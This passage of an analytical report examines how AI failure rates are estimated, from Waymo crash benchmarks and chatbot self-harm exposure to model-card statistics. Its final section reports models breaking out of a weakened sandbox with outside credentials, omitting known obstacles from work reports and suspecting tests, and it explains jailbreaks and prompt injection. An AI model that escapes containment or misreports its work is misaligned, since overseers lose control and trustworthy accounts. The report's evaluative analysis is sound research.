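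The IIHS study allows a rough check. Teoh and colleagues used a wider San Francisco area that includes Oakland, and applied neither the district weights nor the correction for unreported crashes. They found that human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's corresponding figure is 6.71. Without the correction for unreported crashes it falls to about 4.6, which is still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. The two studies cover different years and differ in other details, so the districts may not explain all of the gap.

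Against a human benchmark of 1.27, Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 47% lower, instead of 90% lower. This is a deliberately harsh test because it ignores unreported human crashes and the extra danger of the districts where Waymo operates. The size of Waymo's advantage in that city therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

A comparison of human drivers with automated vehicles must also use the same unit for both. Two human-driven cars that hit each other produce one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo puts the 2022 national rate for human drivers at 1.9 police-reported crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would understate the human rate by about 42%.

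A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no one inside to injure, which makes the injury figures look better. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

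The change in federal thresholds may also have lowered the injury count slightly. Suppose a driver bumps into a stopped robotaxi, causes $500 of damage and complains of a sore neck, but nobody goes to hospital. Under the thresholds NHTSA now lists, the company would apparently not have to report this crash. Waymo says it must report every crash with an alleged injury, so it may be reporting such cases anyway. The change doesn't affect counts of serious injuries and airbag deployments, which Waymo (2025) made the focus of its safety page in June 2025, the month the thresholds changed.

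### A separate comparison by the insurers' institute

Waymo's calculation adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the figures for human drivers. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues instead removed the minor crashes from Waymo's figures and compared the rest with the crashes that human drivers had reported to the police.

The researchers first excluded about a quarter of the 977 incidents, mostly because the automated system was off, the incident happened away from a public road, or it wasn't really a crash. All three then judged from the company's description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to the car's expensive sensors because it could make a light scrape look costly.

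The remaining 372 crashes happened while Waymo's cars were driving without a human at the wheel. The researchers judged 25 of them reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the researchers' judgement, which matters a great deal:

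| Which of the 372 crashes count | Crashes | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those judged clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Those judged clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row compares federal reports that include scratches with police-reported human crashes, so it isn't a sensible comparison. But anyone who divided the federal reports by the mileage and looked up the human rate would wrongly conclude that the cars crash almost twice as often as people do.

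As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at how often the federal reports mentioned police involvement. Across all companies, they found it in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably counts too many of the automated cars' crashes. It may instead count too few, because the third group is so large that its 16% adds many cases. If the same shares apply to Waymo's 372 crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them, compared with 64 in the study. Waymo's rate would then be about 1.7 per million miles, still 59% lower than the human rate.

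Some of the detailed results are too uncertain to use. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

The study's method and funding are independent of Waymo, but its mileage figures come from the company. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, both studies would understate its crash rate by about 9%. An error of that size would hardly matter here, because Waymo would have had to report about three times as many miles as its cars drove to account for the whole IIHS result.

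Insurance claims provide a partial check on crash reports because the injured party files them, not Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% lower than those for people driving recent car models. Waymo's involvement makes this study less independent than the IIHS one, but a failure to report crashes to NHTSA would not easily explain its results.

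### Comparing crashes without knowing the mileage

Most other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates in this way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead examines what kinds of crashes automated cars have. This analysis doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports.

Jang used a language model to sort the reports by type of crash. He compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes that human drivers had reported to the police. Like the IIHS researchers, he first had to remove minor crashes, so he tried several definitions of a reportable crash and trusted only the differences that appeared under all of them.

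Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the automated cars' share was between 19% and 56% of the human drivers' share. The first result is less certain because it depends on a language model recognising these turns, and there is no good way to check that from the federal forms.

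Jang also looked at who hit whom in the more serious rear-end collisions. Automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the ratio was one to one. This suggests that automated cars are good at avoiding the vehicle ahead. But if they brake abruptly and cause others to hit them, the ratio would make them look better than they are.

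The mix of crash types can't replace a failure rate, because if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type, the mix would stay the same.

The paper also identifies ways to misread the federal data. When no human is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the "None" cases from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might mistake them for a sample of the whole industry.

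A tow is also poor evidence that a crash was severe, because companies often tow an automated car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed towing, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

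The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can affect how others classify the crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model, which was given only the company's description, classified just seven of them that way. Human readers might do better, but they too can only judge what the company wrote. In almost half of the crashes where another field named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police, and the model classified those crashes as not reportable.

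### When compliance data are mistaken for an evaluation

Lin and colleagues use driverless cars to make a broader argument about reports that regulators collect to monitor companies and find defects. Others then treat these reports as if they were designed to compare products. The reports can be accurate and still not support the comparison, and Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which the data can fail to match the claim.

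A *construct mismatch* occurs when the recorded event poorly measures the quality people care about. Disengagements are the clearest example, because they partly measure how cautious the test drivers are. An *exposure mismatch* occurs when someone compares counts without adjusting for how many opportunities each system had to fail, for example by ranking companies on their total number of federal crash reports.

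A *domain mismatch* occurs when a claim covers conditions that the data don't. Waymo's comparison comes from city streets in places with little snow, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. A *capture mismatch* occurs when one system's failures are more likely to be recorded than another's. For example, one Level 2 manufacturer may receive crash data automatically while another doesn't.

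Lin and colleagues add that the company with the most complete data usually also has the most to gain from a good result. They think a company's own analysis still has some value. They want evaluators to start from the claim and state in advance what counts as a failure, what the exposure is, which conditions the claim covers and who controls the data. They call this an "evaluation contract", but they haven't yet tried it on a real comparison.

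Their argument works well against rankings based on disengagements or raw crash counts, which have several of these problems. It is weaker against the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Injuries are close to what people mean by safety, the number of miles driven is known, and two groups have dealt with unreported crashes in different ways. The domain is the weakest part of the comparison, as the San Francisco benchmarks show. This evidence does not apply to other companies' cars, and a future version of Waymo's software could perform differently.

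### Medical devices, drugs and aircraft

Reporting is also mandatory for medical devices that use AI, but there is much less information about how much the devices are used. US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Doctors and patients can add reports voluntarily.

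The FDA warns that nobody can work out from this database alone how often an event occurs, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, nobody has verified that the device caused the harm, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. In the observation formula, both the exposure and the reporting probability are unknown.

*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined adverse-event reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. It found fewer than a thousand reports for more than 800 devices, and nearly all the reports concerned a few devices. Many reports also lacked basic information about the event. The other devices may be very safe, but they may also be little used or fail in ways that nobody notices.

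The last possibility is a particular concern for AI. A nurse will notice a broken pump, but if software that reads scans becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary difficult case. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system suits sudden malfunctions better than this kind of gradual decline.

Research on drug side effects suggests how low the reporting probability can be. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with a more complete count. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. If that figure applied to a particular drug, 60 reports would imply about 1,000 cases.

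The studies varied widely, with the middle half finding that between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported. At those rates, 60 reports could represent anywhere from about 330 to 3,000 cases. Even for serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. These figures mainly concern voluntary reports by doctors, so they may overstate underreporting by companies that are legally required to report. But a manufacturer can report only the problems it hears about, and it often hears about them from the same doctors.

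Aviation has some of the best safety records of any industry, and its reports are incomplete too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combines 279,485 accidents and incidents from official databases and other collections around the world. The combined data contain no flight hours or departures, so they can't give a rate by themselves. Kolomiiets chose not to use capture-recapture to estimate how many events are missing, because the collections that could have served as an independent list were already among his sources.

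Research helps explain gaps in incident reporting. Pilots in Greece told interviewers that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting incidents. In the United States, voluntary reports tended to increase after accidents, so the chance that an incident gets reported can change just when people are most interested in the trend.

In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and others can voluntarily report safety problems. NASA tells users of the data that the number of reports of a problem is only the minimum number of times it occurred. It considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals because they can explain how an event happened.

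## Estimating how much a system was used

Waymo publishes its mileage, so anyone can calculate its crash rate. Most AI companies publish nothing comparable, so researchers who want a failure rate or a trend have to estimate how much a system was used. They first have to choose a unit, and few other AI systems have one as obvious as miles driven.

### Three rates from the same harms

Santoro compares three units for measuring the use of AI in health care. The smallest is the model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of these. The next is the assisted decision, in which a doctor responds to a recommendation from the system. The largest is the patient encounter, meaning any visit or stay during which an AI system was active.

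Suppose reviewers at a hospital link 40 cases of harm to its AI systems in one year and 44 in the next. The number of patients stays the same, but doctors consult the systems more often, and a new program doubles the number of risk scores.

| Unit | Number in year 1 | Harms per 100,000 | Number in year 2 | Harms per 100,000 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 4,000,000 | 1 | 8,000,000 | 0.55 | 45% lower |
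| Assisted decision | 80,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 44 | 12% lower |
| Patient encounter | 20,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 220 | 10% higher |

All three rates are correct, but only some show improvement. The rate per output fell mainly because the hospital produced more scores, many of which nobody read. The rate per encounter is closest to what a patient would want to know, although it counts a visit where AI played a trivial part the same as one where AI determined the diagnosis.

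Hospitals can estimate the number of encounters from the records they already keep. Most electronic records don't mark which decisions AI influenced, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Tracing a harm to one output among hundreds would take far more documentation than current systems support. Even an accurate rate of harm per decision wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm, because showing that requires comparing these patients with patients whose doctors worked without it.

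### The SORT method

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts choose the unit before they start counting. Their SORT method builds a question from four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For the railway chatbot, the question could be how many of the passengers who ask about refunds lose money each year because of a wrong answer.

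The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, and grades each estimate by the evidence behind it.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source measures it directly | Crash reports required by law |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources | Census figures and a survey on exposure to scams |
| 3 | Experts give a plausible range | A harm with no usable public figures |
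| 4 | The analyst abstains | The range is too wide, or the experts can't agree |

A range is too wide if its top is more than 100 times its bottom. The analyst is only as confident in the result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

Mengesha and colleagues, for example, made no estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In the breach data they used, the number of breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while the total for the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years, about 70% of the sector's breaches had no recorded firm size, so the fall at large firms could easily be a result of the missing data. They also had no way to count failed attacks.

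When the evidence is good enough, the result gets one of four labels. "Escalating" means that exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "receding" means that neither is. "Mitigating" means that exposure is rising while harm per use is falling, and "concentrating" means the reverse. The labels describe only direction, so total harm can be large and growing under a "mitigating" label.

### The self-harm estimate, step by step

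The main worked example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues began with ChatGPT's weekly user count, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed 18% of these users were in the United States, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the figure up to all chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. They assumed 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

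Finally, they estimated how often the chatbots responded badly, again using figures for ChatGPT. They put the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
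| Failing share | 60% | 33% |

Failing conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure rose by a factor of 3. Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level, so the label is "mitigating".

Using the database entries would have led to the opposite conclusion, because dividing them by the same exposure gives 0.5 entries per million conversations in 2024 and 1 per million in 2025, a doubling. But the software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search the database is designed to give no answer if either period has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

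The same inputs imply over 600,000 failing conversations in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the monthly figure fell sharply in August and again in October. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

### Why the label gets only 58.6%

Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They draw many random values from distributions with roughly these limits and classify each draw, counting changes of less than about 5% as no change.

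Under these assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. Because the draws are split, the method reduces the weight of both results. It subtracts 14 from 82 and divides the resulting 68% between the two directions in proportion to their draws. This gives 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and the remaining 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore lower than the chance that harm per conversation fell, which is about 82% under the same assumptions.

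The result also depends on error factors that Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. "Mitigating" would get about 39% if the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, and about 79% if they could be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The random draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failing share. Dividing harm by exposure therefore gives back the average failing share, which was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. An error in the 0.15% would not affect the fall to 0.55 if it was the same throughout, and errors in the number of users would affect the fall only by changing each month's weight. The fall comes almost entirely from the assumed drop in the failing share from 60% to 20% and then 8%.

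### One share for every chatbot and both years

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It described this as an initial analysis and warned that the estimate could change substantially.

OpenAI's definition is narrower than the SORT question's, because many people seek support about self-harm without expressing a plan or intent. The company also counted users rather than conversations, and one user can have several such conversations in a week. Both differences would make the estimates of 4 million and 12 million conversations too low.

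False alarms would make the reported shares too high. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users show the signs the software looks for, and it finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. The reported share would then be about 0.15%, three times the true share.

If the share is wrong by the same factor in both years, the error changes the level of the estimates but not their trends. A true share of 0.3% in both years would double the estimates of both exposure and harm.

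A change between the two years in the share of conversations that failed would matter more. If the share was 0.15% in both years, the number of failing conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. If it was 0.15% in 2025 but above 0.25% in 2024, the number fell. If the 2024 share was half the 2025 share, the number more than tripled.

People's use of ChatGPT has changed. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1%. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use it more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has more chances to mention suicidal thoughts in a given week, so the share may have been lower in 2024. Neither source measures this directly.

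Applying ChatGPT's share to other chatbots adds another error, which grew as the percentage of users on ChatGPT fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If the true share at other chatbots was half of ChatGPT's, the exposure estimate would be about 11% too high at the start and 25% too high at the end. Companion apps may have a higher share than ChatGPT, because some people use them for emotional support. Character.AI, the largest companion app, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025.

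In August 2026, well after OpenAI published the 0.15% figure, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied it by 900 million users to get over 1.35 million people a week.

Companies have begun to publish more about how much people use their systems. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing that group separately. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which found that fewer than 2% of them use the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping. These figures measure time spent, but an analyst would still need to know how many conversations concerned self-harm.

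### Difficult tests and ordinary conversations

The shares of failing answers come from OpenAI's tests. In one test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Studies that sample real conversations could show how far such tests differ from real use.

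OpenAI's standard was also stricter than the SORT question. It counted any answer that did not fully meet the company's guidelines as a failure, which could include one that clearly discouraged self-harm but left out something else the company wanted. Both problems probably make the estimated level of harm too high. If the true failing shares were a tenth of those assumed, there would have been 240,000 failing conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. Harm per conversation would still have fallen to 55% of its earlier level.

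The trend holds only if answers in ordinary conversations improved as much as those in the tests. Some evidence suggests they did for the October update. OpenAI estimates that the failure rate in real use fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards, close to the 61% reduction in the test.

The evidence is weaker for the change from GPT-4o, the model before GPT-5. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer bad answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The assumed drop from 60% to 8% is a much larger reduction, 87%. If the October version failed in 9% of conversations, a 52% reduction would mean that GPT-4o failed in only about 19%.

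With failing shares of 19%, 23% and 9% for the three models, harm per conversation would have fallen to about 0.86 of its 2024 level, instead of 0.55. Failing conversations would have risen from about 0.75 million to 1.9 million, and the "mitigating" label would get only about 12%. This alternative is no more reliable than the original, because it combines tests with different conversations and graders. But it uses figures from the same OpenAI publication and removes most of the improvement.

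The two estimates differ so much partly because OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes. It also published nothing on models before GPT-4o, so the 60% figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

The tests also changed. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI scored the August version at 0.874 and the October version at 0.933 on conversations about intent to self-harm. About two weeks later, the system card for GPT-5.1 listed both versions at 0.893. On requests for instructions, the October version still scored higher, at 0.943 compared with 0.858. An analyst using only the intent scores would find a large improvement in the first document and none in the second.

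### Software popularity as a measure of deepfakes

No company has figures for the total use of deepfakes. Nobody counts any of the three possible measures of exposure that Santoro lists: the number of fake files made, the number of people who saw them, and the number of situations in which they could do harm.

Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software as a proxy for how much it was used. GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They then examined 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025.

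Their statistical model predicted the number of incidents each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers, and found that it rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. They therefore argue that the underlying risk rose about a year before the raw count surged in 2023.

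The exact date of the break is doubtful. The main analysis used a 24-month half-life. When the researchers repeated the analysis to test that choice, the 24-month half-life put the break in September 2021, and shorter ones put it in February 2022. In a more detailed version of the main analysis, the period of elevated risk began only in January 2023, when the raw count also rose. The researchers emphasise that every version shows a low period followed by a higher one, a pattern that is better supported than the date.

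The higher period may not reflect greater risk per use. Many people who star a project never make a deepfake, and a fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service adds no stars. The model's time trend also allows for some growth, so the gap measures departures from expected growth rather than a failure rate.

From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk fell almost to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the stars just grew faster than the incidents.

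### An index of incidents against usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to advanced AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile, but no such figure exists, so they compared the growth of two indexes.

The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, or in 2024 for some with missing data.

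By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage was about 80% lower than in 2023. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one series at a time, and it fell by 69% to 89%. When they left out two at a time, it fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. In the remaining combination, the incident index contained only company figures, most of which had no data for 2023.

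These checks make it unlikely that one unusual series explains the result, but they can't detect a problem that affects several series at once. Much of the growth in usage may not mean more opportunities for failure. Newer models can use many times more text to work through the same question, and business spending grew 25-fold partly because companies moved to more expensive models for complex tasks. If incidents per conversation stayed the same while each conversation used more text and cost more, the ratio of incidents to usage would fall.

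The incident index counts banned accounts and removed content, which often reflect harms that a company prevented, and the counts rise when the company invests more in detection. Trout and colleagues left out a bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links that made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024. There were good reasons to exclude it, but including it would have made the 2024 count of those actions more than five times as large and the later growth much smaller.

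The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by an average of more than 50% a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection at OpenAI could be hiding a larger improvement. They describe their overall result as directional and don't use it to estimate an incident rate.

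### Has reporting been stable?

Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute levels because a stable bias cancels out when one period is compared with another. They add that the method of measurement must also stay the same.

Several records in this section do not meet that condition. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of AI incidents as the technology becomes routine. If that share fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, a database built from press reports would show an 80% fall in incidents per use even if AI had not improved. Greater public attention has the opposite effect. In the deepfake study, a typical rise in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Press counts also did not track California's collision reports, which is another reason to doubt that coverage is constant.

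Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to self-driving cars, using legally required federal crash reports as Tier 1 evidence. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while their estimate of the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles, and the "mitigating" label got 91%.

They allowed for an error of only about 10% in the crash counts. But the regulator raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025 and removed most double reporting, so the 2025 count would have been lower even if the cars had crashed as often. The new rules would explain the entire fall only if they removed about 740 reports. Some of the fall may well be real, but we can't tell how much from the two totals.

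The mileage is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the whole industry's miles from Waymo's, using the average of Waymo's 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. Using only the share of miles would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 per million miles, and using only the share of crash reports would give about 7.5.

A small change in the share of fraud victims who complain can make fraud appear to rise when it hasn't. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an authority or a consumer body. If 4.8% of victims had complained in 2024 and 7.3% in 2025, there would have been about a million victims in both years. The FBI reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025, so there was no earlier figure to compare them with. Mengesha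 and colleagues left the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassified.

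## Failures disclosed in model cards and system cards

Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate chatbot use from user counts and web traffic. A developer that tests its own model doesn't need to estimate use, because it chooses how many prompts to try. Developers publish some of their test results in model cards and system cards, which contain many percentages. Each percentage depends on how the developer designed the test, and the cards describe many other failures without giving a rate.

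A card usually covers how the developer trained the model, what the model is for, its test results and its known limits. The longest cards also assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in a separate document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

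### How a failure figure comes about

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates most of the choices involved, starting with the choice of prompts. For one set of safety tests, OpenAI selected difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. It had introduced these tests because recent models passed almost all of the older ones. As with its 2025 self-harm tests, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

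Choosing prompts this way can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over an old one. Suppose the railway collects the 200 refund questions its chatbot got wrong last year and tries a new version on them. If the new version gets 60 wrong, the failure rate on the test drops from 100% to 30%. But if it also gets wrong 140 of the 99,800 questions the old version answered correctly, both versions fail on 200 questions in total and are equally reliable.

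OpenAI's jailbreak tests have a milder form of this problem. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly. Part of Astra's lead over them comes from how OpenAI built the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

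How often a system fails also depends on the number of attempts. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an AI agent will follow them. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI counts the model as passing only if it resists every attack in a series.

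Someone then has to decide which answers are failures. OpenAI counts answers that break its own policies as failures. It advises against comparing most scores with those in older cards because policies, graders and test questions change. The graders also make mistakes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Claude Fable 5.2, thezvi suspects that the model was often right when the marking scheme counted it as wrong, but gives no count of such cases. Like the false alarms in OpenAI's estimate of conversations about suicide, such errors inflate a rate most when real failures are rare.

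Developers also choose whether to test the model alone or with its safeguards. OpenAI ran the difficult prompts and the jailbreaks without the filters that surround the released product, so failures should be less frequent for users than in those tests. It left the protections for users under 18 on when it tested answers to that age group, so figures in the same card can describe different systems.

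Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a biology request, Anthropic has another model, Opus 5, answer it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The failure rate a Fable customer sees on biology questions would therefore depend partly on Opus 5.

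The version tested may also differ from the one released. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) contains results for a "near-final" version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one, as thezvi notes.

Finally, developers sometimes get the test settings wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the test. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark. Developers can change a card's figures after publication, so it is worth checking them before quoting.

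### Rates, comparisons and descriptions

Developers report failures in several forms, even for their latest models:

| Failure | Model | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside a weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios |
| Following hidden instructions | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% per attempt, with no number of attempts beside it |
| Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | In the overview: about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, over 54,000 tasks |
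| Leaving known obstacles out of work reports | GPT-6.2 Astra | In the overview: "more likely" than GPT-6 Astra |
| Overrating the novelty of research ideas | Claude Mythos 5.2 | A description, with no rate |
| Hallucinations | Gemini 4 Argon | In the list of limitations: named, with no rate |

Only the first entry has both a rate and a number of trials. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems, and set tasks in it. A model could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, or about 56 times.

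Readers can use the number of trials to work out how much chance could have affected the result. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate is about 2.4% to 4.0%, if the scenarios were independent. Mythos 5.2 therefore did far better than Mythos 5.1, which broke out in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5, which did so in 39%. But its rate is too close to Opus 5.5's 3.3% to show which of the two does better. The 3.1% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary work, where few tasks require a model to break out of anything. The new models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

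The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. A flag is only a suspected failure. Chance could easily explain a drop from 10 flags to 5 but not one from 1,000 to 500, so readers need the number of flags, as well as the number of tasks, to judge the difference.

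*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the November card for OpenAI's next models, quotes an overview that lists several problems. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and they had become easier to jailbreak until OpenAI adjusted them. The overview gives the direction of each change but not the rates, so omissions could have risen, for example, from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

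Developers describe other failures without giving numbers. Anthropic reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2's help with biology research, such as citing papers of little relevance and exaggerating how new a minor variation is. Biologists can use this warning to decide what to check, but they can't estimate a failure rate from it, because "pervasive" could mean one answer in five or nearly all of them.

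The limitations section of Gemini 4 Argon's model card mentions hallucinations and occasional slowdowns. An outside company, Artificial Analysis, did publish hallucination rates, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports as 15% for Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. These are benchmark results, so they don't show how often either model invents facts in everyday use.

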